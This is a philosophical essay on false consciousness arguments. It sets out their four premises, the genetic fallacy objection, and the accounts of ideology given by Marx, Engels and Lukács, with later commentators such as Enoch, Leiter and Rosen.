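# False consciousness arguments from Marx to Lukes' third dimension of power

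## What a false consciousness argument claims

False consciousness is a term from Marxist social theory for people's misunderstanding of their own situation, motives or interests in a way that serves those who have power over them. Daniel Little, in *False consciousness*, applies it to workers, peasants and serfs whose picture of social relations hides the exploitation in them. A false consciousness argument claims that if power over people has shaped what they want, then what they say they want deserves less weight than it otherwise would.

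A woman grows up in a conservative community where wives commonly go short of food so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same. Nobody forces her, and if asked, she says she would rather her husband had plenty than that she had enough. The philosopher David Enoch relies heavily on this example in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020). It derives from reports by the philosopher Serene Khader.

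John Stuart Mill came close to treating women's endorsement as decisive in the case of Mormon polygamy. In 1859 he condemned the practice in very strong terms but opposed using state force against it, because it was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it". Enoch thinks Mill should have looked further into that consent, though he allows for kinder readings, including one on which Mill's real target was ordinary Christian marriage. Consent matters a great deal because it distinguishes a gift from a theft, but its significance depends on the conditions in which people give it. A man who hands his wallet to a robber, even eagerly, has not given a gift. The hard cases are those in which upbringing, rather than a threat, has shaped a person's consent.

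### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People accept or prefer an arrangement.
2. The arrangement works against their interests.
3. The power of those who gain from the arrangement produces the acceptance.
4. A preference with that kind of origin has less authority than other preferences.

Therefore others may discount the preference. Discounting means giving it less weight than other preferences, or none, when deciding what to do.

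Few writers in the tradition state the false consciousness argument outright. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels set out its core in the 1840s, and Engels used the phrase "false consciousness" in a letter of 1893, ten years after Marx's death. Georg Lukács developed the concept in 1923. Antonio Gramsci, writing in prison in the 1930s, focused on the consent of the ruled. Herbert Marcuse wrote about their needs in 1964, and in 1974 Steven Lukes wrote about power that works by shaping what people want. More recently, Tommie Shelby, Sally Haslanger and Jason Stanley have revived the criticism of ideology within English-language analytic philosophy. Most of this newer work rests on moral claims about injustice. *Ideology Critique without Morality* (Aytac and Rossi 2023) proposes to rest the criticism on claims about evidence instead.

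Each premise contains a word that needs defining. "Preference" here means a stated preference, that is, what a person says or shows by choice that they want, before anyone corrects or reweights it. Preferences are comparative. A Mormon woman who would rather be a man's third wife than stay single in her community has not said whether she would choose polygamy over life in a more equal society. As Enoch points out, she has consented to one option over another, which is different from consenting to the set of options. Acceptance also varies in degree. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who did not complain when the brick kiln where she worked paid women less for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma knew that this was how things were and would be. Her silence could be approval or resignation, and if it is resignation, there is hardly a preference to discount.

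An interest is what is good for a person or, on a rival account, what they would want under better conditions. On either account, people can be wrong about their interests. According to Leiter's *How Are Ideologies False?* (2025), the only view that rules out such mistakes is one popular with some economists, that a person's interests are whatever their actual desires or choices reveal. If that were right, nobody could prefer an arrangement that worked against their interests, and premises 1 and 2 could never both be true. Leiter rejects this view because people want things out of ignorance and would see the problem themselves if they knew more. He also separates mistakes about ends (intrinsic interests) from mistakes about the means to them (extrinsic interests). The woman who goes hungry might be mistaken about an end, thinking her own health counts for little, or about means, valuing her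 health but wrongly believing that her sons will thrive only if she eats less.

Domination is power over people that works against their interests and leaves them less free to live by their own judgment. Theorists disagree about whether the powerful have to use that power. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) contrasts the republican conception, on which holding arbitrary power over others is enough, with that of the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams seems to have had in mind power in use, as in tyranny or indoctrination. Premise 3 is compatible with both conceptions, since tenants whom a landlord could evict at any moment may learn to want very little from him even if he does nothing. Nobody has to plan the effect, either. But premise 3 does require that the power caused what these people think or want, and that they would have thought or wanted something else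 without it.

Leiter stresses that only beliefs can be false. A desire can be painful or frustrated, but it can't be true or false. So the woman's wish that her husband eat well is not false, though her belief that he needs the extra food may be. Michael Rosen, another philosopher who writes on ideology, uses "false" much more loosely and offers "defective" to readers who find that uncomfortable. On Leiter's stricter usage, a critic who finds fault with a preference has to say whether the fault lies in a belief behind it or in how the person came to have it.

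### Three simpler arguments

A false consciousness argument claims more than that people lack information. Enoch's example is a low-income Walmart employee who believes he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, although nobody in his family has ever gone to college and probably nobody will, and who bases his political choices on that belief. Taken by itself, this is an ordinary error, which one would ordinarily correct by supplying the facts. Leiter mentions a similar error, made by people who thought COVID-19 was no worse than flu, whom one can correct by pointing to how the virus behaves. He calls a set of beliefs ideological when its errors tend to favour a dominant class at the expense of a much larger subordinate one. Enoch's employee fits that description once it turns out that an unjust social order spends resources on spreading the belief. Supplying the facts may then achieve little,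 because others keep spreading the error.

Another simpler complaint is that people are under threat and only pretending to accept their situation. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Where it happens, premise 1 is false because there is no acceptance to explain, and the remedy is to remove the threat and ask again. But pretence can be hard to tell from conviction. UNICEF's *Attitudes and social norms on violence* explains that household surveys in many countries ask women whether a husband is justified in hitting or beating his wife if she goes out without telling him, neglects the children, argues with him, refuses sex or burns the food. The Population Reference Bureau's *Most Women in Afghanistan Justify Domestic Violence* reports a survey in which 92 percent of Afghan women accepted at least one of these reasons, 78 percent accepted going out without telling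 the husband, and only 31 percent accepted burnt food. The wide gap between the last two figures suggests that the women were weighing the reasons and not just agreeing with whatever the interviewer read out, though they could still have been weighing which answers were safe to give.

A false consciousness argument also claims more than that people's values are bad, for example that starving oneself for a well-fed husband is a terrible thing to want. Enoch makes a good case for this with two examples. In the first, a woman makes the same sacrifice purely out of love, in a place where neither custom nor other people's expectations push her towards it. One might try to talk her out of it, but it would be odd to say that the preference was not really hers. In the second, someone uses unjust means to turn a person's bad preferences into good ones, and something is still wrong even though the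 content has improved. In both cases the verdict depends on how the preference was formed, whatever one thinks of its content.

### The genetic fallacy

Because premise 4 relies on history, it is open to an old objection, that it commits the genetic fallacy. This is the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for and against it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives an example. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders, and when Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry publicized the finding's Nazi origin, which had no bearing on whether the smoke was harmful.

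Amia Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* traces the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel in 1934. At about the same time Hans Reichenbach, who had lost his post in Berlin and was writing in Istanbul, distinguished how someone discovers a theory from whether the theory is justified. Srinivasan thinks he meant to counter the Nazis' condemnation of theories of "Jewish origin". The rule against judging ideas by their origins has therefore protected people from power, and a critic of ideology should not dismiss it.

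Still, origins are sometimes relevant, and Klement (2002) explains when in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*. If a belief comes from a usually reliable process, such as looking at a cat on a mat in good light, that is a reason to think it true. If it comes from a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, the belief loses whatever support it seemed to have. But the ball is right half the time, so the fact that a belief came from it is no evidence that the belief is false. Only a process that is wrong more often than right would provide such evidence, and those are rare.

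This limits what premise 4 can show. Suppose a woman believes that she needs less food than she is getting, and that the men who eat her share taught her so. Her belief is then poor evidence of what she needs, but the way she acquired it isn't evidence that it is false. Showing that she is going hungry requires looking at her health, so premise 2 needs its own evidence. A careless critic argues in a circle, inferring the harm from the indoctrination, and then the indoctrination from the harm, on the grounds that nobody would freely accept it.

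False consciousness arguments raise the question of whether power is a reliable source of beliefs. Aytac and Rossi imagine a patriarchal society in which everyone believes that "father has everyone's best interests at heart", and the belief persists because fathers instil it. Father may be right, but he is judging his own case. People of every rank reason in ways that flatter their group, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, but only a dominant group can spread its flattering conclusions to everyone else and shield them from challenge. *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell us About Politics?* (2025) defends much the same position with the theory that justified beliefs are those that come from reliable processes.

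Aytac and Rossi answer the charge of genetic fallacy. In their example, one person supports absolute monarchy because of childhood indoctrination, and another because Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* persuaded them. They seem right that exposing the indoctrination discredits the first person's support but doesn't affect Hobbes's arguments, though this is a modest result.

Williams had already proposed a rule close to premise 4. Under his Critical Theory Principle, acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that same coercive power produced the acceptance. Aytac thinks this rule is too broad. Some citizens may accept a state's justification for its power because the state's use of force against third parties is part of their social identity. The state's power has produced their acceptance, although nobody has coerced them. If Aytac is right, premise 3 must refer to power over the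 people whose acceptance is in question.

Srinivasan doubts that any argument from origins can show that a belief is unjustified. A critic might tell a feminist that she holds her views only because left-wing teachers drilled them into her. She could answer that she reached them by reflecting on women's experience, and that patriarchal beliefs are the ones that come from a false ideology. Deciding who is right about how these beliefs were formed already requires taking a side on feminism. Srinivasan adds that the critic's own theory of knowledge is equally a product of time and place (studying philosophy at Oxford, for example, makes someone more likely to hold a certain principle about knowledge), so the critic's reasoning threatens to undermine itself. Aytac and Rossi are less exposed to this second problem because they object only to self-justifying power, not to contingent origins in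 general. The first problem is harder to avoid, because people who disagree about whether an upbringing was education or domination will also disagree about premise 3.

These points concern beliefs, but the argument is about preferences. Perhaps a preference has authority partly because it is evidence of what is good for the person, and to that extent Klement's points apply to preferences too. But people also care about preferences because they care about people running their own lives. Enoch builds on this. He argues that consent has force because it is valuable to be the author of one's own life, and that a woman who acts on a preference shaped by injustice against her realises little or none of that value. On this view, a preference's origin is part of what gives it a claim on others, so asking about it is not a fallacy.

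Nearly everything people want has some injustice in its past, so this answer requires Enoch to say which connections to injustice matter. He imagines a kidnapper who locks someone for years in a room that happens to contain a piano. The victim comes to love playing and continues after being released. Nobody would call that love of music inauthentic, because the wrongness of the kidnapping was incidental to it. Enoch admits that he has no exact account of the difference, and relies on the thought that people can often recognise such cases when they see them. He treats the rest as a matter of degree: the graver the injustice and the larger its part in shaping the preference, the less authentic the preference is.

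### How much follows

"Others may discount the preference" can mean anything from doubting it to imposing a ban. In the mildest version, the preference is suspect, so a village elder can no longer cite the contentment of hungry wives as proof that the custom is fair. This weakens the position of people who defend the custom, but doesn't interfere with the wives. Aytac and Rossi want roughly this conclusion. They say that once a critic has discredited the justification for a practice, people have some reason to withdraw support from it, at least until somebody offers a better justification.

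A stronger conclusion is that others may argue against the preference. People may already do that without a theory of ideology, so the four premises mostly give them arguments to use. Williams thought that a person who discovers that somebody's power is the sole reason she accepts a moral claim has no reason to go on accepting it. On this view, she discounts the claim herself. She may also keep her preference after learning how it was formed, and Enoch allows that she can make it her own by knowingly endorsing it.

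Overriding the preference, for example by outlawing the custom or making her eat, is a separate question. Enoch accepts what he calls a dangerous conclusion, that when injustice has shaped a choice, respect for autonomy gives us less reason to leave it alone, and may give us none. But he insists that this doesn't give anyone a positive reason to interfere. Interventions are expensive and tend to work only in part. Outsiders will struggle to tell a woman whose preferences injustice has distorted from one who has calmly chosen the best of some bad options, and taking that option away from the second woman only makes her life worse. The decision is also hers to make. Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the final say over one's own affairs, and a woman can lack much of the first while keeping her full claim to the second.

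Anyone who wants to override her on the basis of the four premises has to add that the intervention would do more good than harm, that this benefit justifies taking the final decision from her, and that the people intervening are fit to judge. The charge of vanguard paternalism, that a small group is overruling people because it thinks it knows their interests better than they do, is aimed at those who omit these further premises.

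## Ideology in Marx and Engels

According to premise 3, people accept an arrangement because of the power of those who gain from it. In *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels tried to explain how this could happen. They wrote the book, an attack on the German philosophers of their day, in 1845 and 1846 but never managed to publish it. Critics who follow them use "ideology" for a body of beliefs and attitudes that helps sustain domination by misrepresenting it.

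### The means of mental production

Marx and Engels write that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas." Their reason is that whoever owns the means of material production, such as land and factories, also controls the means of mental production, so people who lack those means are generally subject to the owners' ideas. Labour is also divided within the ruling class. Some members make a living as thinkers, perfecting the class's illusions about itself, while the others are too busy running things to make up their own and adopt these instead. The two groups may quarrel, but they stop as soon as anything threatens the class as a whole.

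Marx and Engels give the example of a country where the king, the aristocracy and the bourgeoisie (the owners of capital) are competing for power and none has won. The separation of powers becomes the dominant doctrine there, and its supporters proclaim it an "eternal law".

A class rising to power also needs allies, so it has to present its own interest as everyone's. Marx and Engels admit that this is partly true at first, because the rising class and the other subordinate classes share an interest in removing the same rulers. Workers may therefore be right to side with factory owners against a king, and go wrong only in trusting the owners afterwards.

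In *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*, the philosopher Peter Baumann (2025) finds large gaps in this mechanism. Marx and Engels don't say whether the means of mental production are education, free time, protection from censorship or something else. Nor do they show that owning factories brings control of these means, or that controlling them makes anyone believe anything. Baumann gives the example of an absolute monarch, who has power over his court musicians but doesn't usually rule them in musical matters.

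Schools are probably the best case for the mechanism. Leiter cites the historian Sandra Maß on British and German textbooks from the first half of the nineteenth century, which mixed economics with moral instruction to give the lower orders a work ethic. Orphans and pauper children in particular had to learn frugality and manual labour, so that they would become upstanding citizens instead of "feral idlers". So people with power over the poor did try to shape what they believed. This doesn't show whether the children believed what they were taught, or what they would have thought otherwise.

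In *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, a 2000 article that restates and defends his book *On Voluntary Servitude*, Rosen notices that Marx relies on two different theories of where ideas come from. The rulers form ideas that suit their interests, as anybody might. The ruled have interests too, but Marx has them absorb whatever ideas they get from the rulers' institutions. Rosen finds the account of the rulers quite plausible, but he is puzzled about why the people who lose out would accept the rulers' ideas.

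Marx and Engels were inconsistent about whether workers accept the ideas of the ruling class. Elsewhere in *The German Ideology*, they write that the philosophers' notions do not exist for the proletariat, the class of wage workers, and that circumstances long ago dissolved any religion it had.

### Commodity fetishism

In *Capital* (1867), Marx describes an illusion that people can acquire without teachers or newspapers. He calls it the fetishism of commodities. A commodity is a useful thing that someone produces for sale.

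Weavers and tailors in a market economy work separately and come into contact only when they exchange their products. They then see a ratio, so much linen for one coat. According to Marx's theory of value, the ratio depends on how much labour society needs to make each product, so the exchange is really a relation between the weaver's work and the tailor's. But to them, linen and coats seem to have a worth of their own, much as they have a weight. Marx says that once the ratios become stable, a ton of iron and two ounces of gold seem as naturally equal in value as a pound of iron and a pound of gold are in weight. He calls this "fetishism", by comparison with religion, in which people treat the products of their own imagination as independent living beings.

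In *Capital*, Marx argues that buying and selling makes value look like a natural property of goods. Workers and factory owners both get this impression without anyone persuading them of it, and they keep it even after learning the truth. Marx compares this to air, which stayed the same after chemists discovered the gases in it. He expected the impression to disappear only when people freely joined together to plan production.

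In *Capital*, Marx contrasts the market with the Middle Ages, when every serf knew that he was giving his lord a definite quantity of his own labour. He argues elsewhere in the book that wages hide the unpaid labour that factory workers give their employers, because a day's wage looks like payment for the whole day's work. Marx thought that in this respect the serf understood his position better than the wage worker did.

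Most economists now reject the labour theory of value, and without it prices do not conceal what Marx thought they concealed. A weaker claim survives, that people treat prices and wages as facts of nature when they partly depend on laws and institutions that could be different. Baumann objects that even the original theory doesn't explain how people acquire particular false beliefs about their society, or how those beliefs keep the society stable against the interests of the people who hold them. Fetishism also doesn't fit premise 3 easily, because the market causes the error. A critic who wants to blame power has to argue that market relations are themselves a way in which some people dominate others.

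### Engels' letter to Mehring

The phrase "false consciousness" comes from *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter of 14 July 1893 in which Engels thanked the historian for a book. Its appendix discussed historical materialism, the theory that economic conditions ultimately explain law, politics and ideas. Engels admired the appendix but thought that Mehring, like Marx and himself, had been so keen to trace ideas back to economic facts that he had neglected how people come to have them.

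Engels illustrates the process with "the so-called thinker", who might be a theologian, a lawyer or a philosopher. This man thinks consciously but "with a false consciousness", since he does not know his real motives and imagines others. He gets his material from earlier thinkers and never looks for a source outside thought. The history of his subject then seems to him a series of intellectual victories, with Luther overcoming Catholicism and Hegel overcoming Kant. Engels mocks people who see Adam Smith's economics this way, as the discovery of something that had always been true. On their view, he says, Richard the Lionheart could have saved everyone five hundred years of misery by introducing free trade instead of going on crusade.

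The letter is about intellectuals who are mistaken about themselves, whereas later theories are about workers who are mistaken about society or their own interests. Someone could easily make one of these mistakes without the other. Smith, for example, may not have known what drew him to free trade but may still have been right about it.

It is not entirely clear what the thinker fails to know. Engels speaks of "motives" in Dona Torr's translation but of "driving forces" in Sidney Hook's. A hidden motive suggests self-deception, whereas a driving force could simply be an economic change the thinker has never heard of. Hardly anyone knows all the causes of their beliefs, so ignorance of that sort does very little to discredit them.

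Marx never used the phrase "false consciousness". McCarney (2005) makes this point in *Ideology and False Consciousness* against the political theorist John Plamenatz, who had written that Marx often called ideology "false consciousness". Engels used the phrase explicitly only once, in his letter to Mehring, and soon afterwards warned another correspondent not to weigh every word of his letters.

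McCarney also denies that ideology was a theory of error for Marx. In 1859 Marx listed law, politics, religion, art and philosophy as ideological forms in which people "become conscious of this conflict and fight it out". The conflict is between a society's productive forces and its relations of production, and people who become conscious of it have recognized something real. Marx also wrote of "ideological deception", which would be redundant if ideology were deceptive by definition.

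The passage people usually quote on the other side is from *The German Ideology*. Translators have Marx and Engels say that "in all ideology" people appear upside down, as in a camera obscura, a dark chamber where light from a small hole throws an inverted image. McCarney thinks the German more naturally means "in the whole ideology", referring to the German idealism the book attacks. In *The Real World of Ideology* (1980), he takes ideology for Marx to be thought that serves class interests.

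McCarney seems to be right about the word "ideology", but this affects the false consciousness argument less than one might expect. He accepts that Marx regularly accused particular ideologies, above all those of the bourgeoisie, of deception and distortion, and the argument only requires cases of that kind.

### How an ideology can be false

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981) the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three ways in which an ideology can be false, which Leiter takes as his starting point:

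- An epistemic mistake concerns what sort of belief one has and what would justify it.
- A functional mistake concerns what the belief does, for example when people don't realise that it helps to legitimise domination.
- A genetic mistake concerns why one holds the belief, when the real motive is one that the believer could not acknowledge and go on believing as before.

A mill owner might believe that low wages make workers thrifty. If he takes this for a finding of economics when it is mostly a moral judgment about the poor, his mistake is epistemic. It is functional if he does not see that the belief helps to keep wages low, and genetic if he holds the belief because it saves him money and could not admit this to himself. On the self-deception reading, Engels' thinker makes a genetic mistake.

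The mill owner could make all three mistakes even if low wages did make workers thrifty. Rosen accepts that ideological beliefs can be true. He imagines a society without scientific astronomy whose members believe that the earth goes round the sun because they see the sun as their king and the earth as the people he rules. Leiter, by contrast, holds that some central belief in an ideology must be false. He doubts that any of Geuss' categories captures Marx's main complaint, that people had false beliefs that worked against their interests.

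Leiter and his co-author Jaime Edwards read Marx as describing two such errors. The Interests Mistake is believing that what benefits one class is in everyone's interest. The Necessity Mistake is believing that an arrangement history happened to produce is natural or unavoidable.

Marx's example of the Interests Mistake is the French Revolution. Peasants and urban workers did the fighting against the monarchy, and the bourgeoisie had to persuade them that personal freedoms, property rights and a modest extension of the vote would emancipate everybody. In Marx's view, these changes emancipated people who had money and education, or could get them at will, but made little difference to the peasants and workers.

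Leiter illustrates the Necessity Mistake with Thomas Malthus, the economist and clergyman, whom Marx despised and called a "bought advocate". Malthus gave two arguments that some must live in luxury while most people toil. He claimed that landlords and other unproductive people keep the economy going by buying luxuries, so society has to protect them. He also claimed that relief for the poor only leads them to have more children, which soon cancels the benefit.

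### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

In both examples, people knew they were badly off. The French peasants knew that they were miserable under the monarchy, and Malthus told the poor that their misery was unavoidable without denying that they were miserable. In Leiter's terms, both groups were right about their intrinsic interests, such as food, shelter and rest, but mistaken about their extrinsic interests, the political and economic arrangements that would get them these things. Leiter finds that Marx mostly, though not exclusively, charges people with this kind of mistake.

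He reads Marx's attacks on morality in the same way. The false belief is that a morality of property rights and free contract is neutral between classes, when owners of capital depend on it and get most of the benefit. Marx need not have thought that "do not steal" is itself false.

A mistake about means is easier to test because the person has already supplied the standard. If she wants her children to eat, the question is whether a given policy feeds them. Malthus' claim about relief is a prediction about births, and one could in principle check it by comparing parishes that gave generous relief with similar ones that gave little. A critic who alleges a mistake about ends has no such standard. Marx believed that human beings need creative work as well as food and rest. Leiter sympathises, and cites the Lascaux cave paintings as evidence that people make beautiful things even in harsh conditions.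 But if a worker says that he would be quite content with better pay and free evenings, the paintings don't show that he is wrong. To show that, the critic needs a theory of interests that doesn't depend on what the worker says he wants.

It is also less condescending to tell people that they are mistaken about means than about ends. The critic accepts what they say they want and disputes only how to get it, and they can check the reasoning for themselves. The charge also doesn't imply that they are stupid, because the effects of a whole economic system on people's lives are hard to work out. Leiter points out that ideologies can exploit this complexity.

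Because of the same complexity, even the questions that are easier to test are still difficult, and Marx himself got one of them wrong. He thought that capitalism was better for most people than feudalism, and that it had to build up enormous productive power before communism could work. According to Leiter, this makes the charge of ideology depend on the date, since belief in bourgeois property rights becomes ideological only once capitalism has built up that power. Marx thought it nearly had. Leiter calls this a mistake about timing that leaves the structure of the critique intact. He is right, but the mistake matters for the people Marx was criticising. If capitalism still had much of that power left to build in 1850, a worker who thought that property rights served the working class might have been right by Marx's own standard.

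People with different politics can make the same accusation. Leiter compares Marxists with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who says that an elite passes off its interest as the general interest. By "elite" Carlson means cosmopolitan liberals, not the owners of capital. Both sides allege an Interests Mistake, and only an account of what benefits most Americans could decide between them.

Rosen thinks ideology is very unlikely to consist mainly of factual beliefs. He expects to find it in values, culture and perhaps people's whole sense of who they are. If he is right, the version of the argument that focuses on means, which is the easiest to defend, applies to fewer cases. It would not cover the hungry wife in Enoch's example, for instance, if she simply thinks her own hunger is unimportant.

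### Does a belief exist because it serves the rulers?

Showing that a belief is false and that its falsity suits the rulers does not show that people hold the belief because it suits the rulers. Many beliefs have convenient effects that do not explain why people hold them. Capitalists profit from sound chemistry, for example, but people accept chemistry on the evidence. Rosen gives the example of the old belief that comets foretell misfortune, which had substantial political consequences but was not ideological merely for that reason.

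A functional explanation explains something by its useful consequences. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, a 1983 essay for the London Review of Books, the social theorist Jon Elster wrote that there is nothing absurd about such explanations as long as one can say how the consequences feed back to sustain their cause. He complained that many social scientists, including Marxists, just point to the benefits.

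Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks let them reach leaves. They can support this explanation because longer-necked giraffes left more offspring. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanation in Marxism, called this kind of support an "elaborating explanation". According to the theory of ideology, as Rosen understands it, societies similarly produce the false consciousness they need to survive, but he knows of no process like natural selection that would explain how they do so.

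Cohen replied that one can have good grounds for a functional explanation before discovering the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. But those naturalists could see that animals are regularly well suited to their surroundings. Rosen denies that we have comparable evidence about societies, since it isn't clear that they generally produce the beliefs that would preserve them. Herzog (1997), in *Review of On Voluntary Servitude*, summarizes the book as concluding that, despite Cohen's efforts, no version of the theory comes close to meeting ordinary standards of scientific explanation.

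Rosen also considers a shorter argument open to Marxists: capitalist societies are oppressive, their members accept them, so the members must suffer from false consciousness, and society must have produced it. He grants the oppression for the sake of argument but says the later steps don't follow. People may put up with a regime without believing in it. Rosen compares them to a lone gunman's hostages, who all know they could overpower him together but have no way to organise it.

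### Possible feedback mechanisms

Engels had already told Mehring that ideas, once economic conditions have produced them, can act back on those conditions. Elster wants to know how. *On Mountains and Molehills* (2014), the philosopher Lorna Finlayson's reply to Rosen, provides material for one answer. Finlayson agrees that oppressed people have trouble coordinating, and makes the hostages' position worse. In her version, they have to form a human pyramid to reach a button on the ceiling that will electrocute the gunman, but no individual hostage has any reason to crouch down and wait for the others to climb up.

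She also returns to the means of mental production. She says the mass media tend to portray the public as apathetic and conservative, and to present discontent as greed or "the politics of envy". People who want change will therefore underestimate how many others want it too. Few will risk going first, and the police can deal with those few. The owners then keep their property, including the media, and the misleading picture continues. This is the kind of feedback loop Elster asks for.

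The loop explains false beliefs about other people's opinions, but not why anyone would think the social order just. A worker who says she would rather not strike may understand her employer accurately but be wrong about what her colleagues think. Her mistake is about means, and one could test for it by telling her what they think and asking again whether she wants to strike.

A feedback loop that runs through schools could shape beliefs more deeply. Employers benefit when workers blame poverty on idleness, and can spend some of the profits on schools that teach this. The loop depends on the intentions of employers and teachers, so it doesn't require society to have purposes. One answer to Rosen's question of why the losers accept the lesson is that children believe most of what their teachers tell them, and a dominant group can keep rival views out of the classroom, as Aytac and Rossi say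 of beliefs in general. But people also learn from parents, workmates and experience, so the lesson may not last.

In commodity fetishism, exchange makes value look like a property of things, but that appearance does little to keep exchange going, because people have to buy food whether or not they understand prices.

Illusions can also survive largely because they comfort the people who have them. Rulers then benefit from the illusions by luck, a possibility that Elster raises in a separate argument against Lukes.

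Premise 3 does not depend on the full theory that Rosen attacks. Baumann thinks that functional explanation only creates extra problems, and is content to call attitudes ideological if they have a social origin and help to sustain the social structure, even when this goes against their holders' basic interests. Premise 3 is narrower in one way, because it requires the attitudes to originate in the power of those who gain from them. It still leaves open whether societies in general get the beliefs they need. A critic of the nineteenth-century schoolbooks would have to show that children who learned from them grew up more accepting of their position than similar children who did not.

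## Lukács on class consciousness and Gramsci on hegemony

Marx's followers had mostly expected workers to take power first where capitalism was most advanced. But the revolution of 1917 came in Russia, a largely agricultural country, and over the next few years risings further west failed. A soviet republic in Hungary lasted from March to August 1919. Italian metalworkers occupied their factories in September 1920 and soon handed them back. In March 1921 the German Communists called for an uprising, and most German workers ignored them.

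Georg Lukács and Antonio Gramsci both lived through such defeats. Lukács, a philosopher from Budapest, held posts in the Hungarian republic's education ministry and its army, and went into exile in Vienna after it fell. Gramsci, a journalist from Sardinia, edited a weekly in Turin that encouraged workers to run the factories themselves. Both men wanted to know why most workers in the West had not joined a revolution that the two believed would have freed them. In asking this, they took premise 2 for granted, since they assumed that the existing order worked against workers' interests, and they also assumed that revolution was the remedy. Some possible answers have nothing to do with what workers believed. A Romanian army, for example, brought down the Hungarian republic.

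### Imputed class consciousness

Lukács set out his view in the essay collection *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). The essay *Class Consciousness* (Lukács 1920) defines his main concept.

Lukács defines class consciousness as what people in a particular economic position would think and feel if they could fully grasp that position, the interests that go with it, and how those interests bear on society as a whole. Such a position might be that of people who own no machinery and have to sell their labour. He "imputes" this consciousness to the class, and it is "neither the sum nor the average" of what the individual members think. He considered evidence of their actual thoughts, of the kind a historian might now find in letters or surveys, to be important material, but he did not think it amounted to class consciousness.

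Suppose every worker in a mill believes that the owner has earned his profits. Lukács would treat this shared belief as a fact about the workers' psychology, not as their class consciousness, because he thinks workers who understood where profits come from would not hold it.

Premise 3 is about what people would have thought if others had not had power over them, whereas Lukács asks what they would think if they fully understood their situation. Even if the mill workers had never heard a sermon or read a newspaper that took the owner's side, they might still not understand profits, because economics is difficult. So a gap between what workers think and what Lukács imputes to them is not evidence that anyone's power produced it.

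Lukács cites Engels' letter to Mehring on false consciousness, but he wanted to do more than call beliefs false. A belief can be reasonable given the believer's position in society and still miss what is happening. A factory owner knows his own costs and competitors well, but a slump looks to him like a force of nature, even though he and other owners helped cause it. Lukács thought that economists on the owner's side could never accept the true explanation, that capital itself causes slumps, because they would have to give up the owner's claim to run society.

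Lukács uses imputed class consciousness both to judge what people think and to explain what they do. He says that it ultimately determines the historically significant actions of a class, even though, by his own account, no worker yet had it in full. He admits that it has no psychological reality, but argues that it is real because it explains the long series of defeats on the way to revolution. But if we infer whether workers had the right consciousness from whether they won, no result could count against the explanation.

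The Hungarian Marxist Ervin Szabó had argued that the peasants lost the German Peasants' War of 1525 because the princes used ruthless force. Lukács replies that the deepest reason was the peasants' class consciousness, and that even a cursory student of the war's military side can see this, but he names no battles. Szabó's explanation seems more natural, and Lukács needed at least to show that peasants with better ideas could have beaten the princes' armies.

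### Reification

Lukács blamed much of the confusion among workers on reification, in which relations between people come to look like things with laws of their own. He developed the idea from Marx's account of commodity fetishism. *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat* argues that the same illusion had spread from the market to the rest of life. A manager divides a job into small timed movements, and the worker who performs one of them faces a process that was running before he arrived and will go on without him. Officials and judges apply ready-made rules to each case. All of them learn to predict the system and adapt to it, and they rarely consider that people made it and could change it.

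Lukács argued that reification makes workers treat connected struggles as separate. Trade unionists bargain over wages and leave government to others. Workers experience a single economic crisis as a succession of events in different countries and industries, so they respond to each on its own. He noticed that workers found their economic mistreatment easier to understand than their political mistreatment, and their cultural mistreatment hardest to understand. He took this as a measure of how much power capitalism still had over their minds.

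Many people do seem to think of the labour market much as they think of the weather. But workers may also deal with their problems separately because some are easier to solve. In November 1918, days after a revolution brought down the Kaiser, German employers agreed with the unions on an eight-hour day, and the employers kept their firms. Lukács would have said, quoting Marx, that the unions were treating effects and leaving the causes alone. A worker who went home two hours earlier could fully understand that and still think the agreement was a good bargain.

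### Why only workers could see society whole

Lukács thought that reification affects everyone, but that only the proletariat could overcome it. In *Class Consciousness*, he argues for this partly by ruling out the other classes. Owners cannot face the truth about economic slumps. Peasants and shopkeepers belong partly to an older economy that capitalism is destroying, so fully understanding their position would show them only that their cause is hopeless.

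Workers are in a different position because they sell their own labour. Unlike a bale of cotton, a worker can know that he is for sale, and by understanding how he came to be for sale he learns something about the whole system. Lukács admits in the essay on reification that this knowledge is not enough, because at first it makes a worker aware only of being on his own, facing conditions that seem to have no cause.

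Lukács also argues from interests. Earlier revolutionary classes wanted to rule, and it helped them not to see clearly what they were doing. The proletariat cannot free itself without abolishing classes altogether, so it has no rule of its own to disguise, and Lukács says that for the proletariat the truth is a weapon. This is partly right, since people who profit from an arrangement have a motive to misunderstand it. But people can lack that motive and still be wrong, as patients often are when they diagnose themselves, despite having every reason to want a correct diagnosis. Some workers also have a motive to misunderstand, because they profit at other workers' expense, as the better-paid men did at the brick kiln where Nussbaum's Jayamma worked.

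### The party as the bearer of class consciousness

Lukács thinks that a correct understanding of the workers' situation is possible and that Marxist theory provides it. He warns his readers never to forget how far "even the most revolutionary worker" is from this understanding. Until workers reach it, somebody else must preserve it, and Lukács gives that role to the Communist Party. Because the party organises people around the theory, he calls it the "organised form" of correct class consciousness.

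The step from the theory to the party is the weakest in Lukács's argument. Even if there is a right answer to what workers would want if they understood everything, it does not follow that any existing organisation knows it. A party's officials have careers and rivalries that can mislead them, just as profits mislead a factory owner. The definition of imputed class consciousness provides no way to choose between two parties that both claim to have it. Nor can workers decide by rejecting one of them, since the definition disregards what they actually think.

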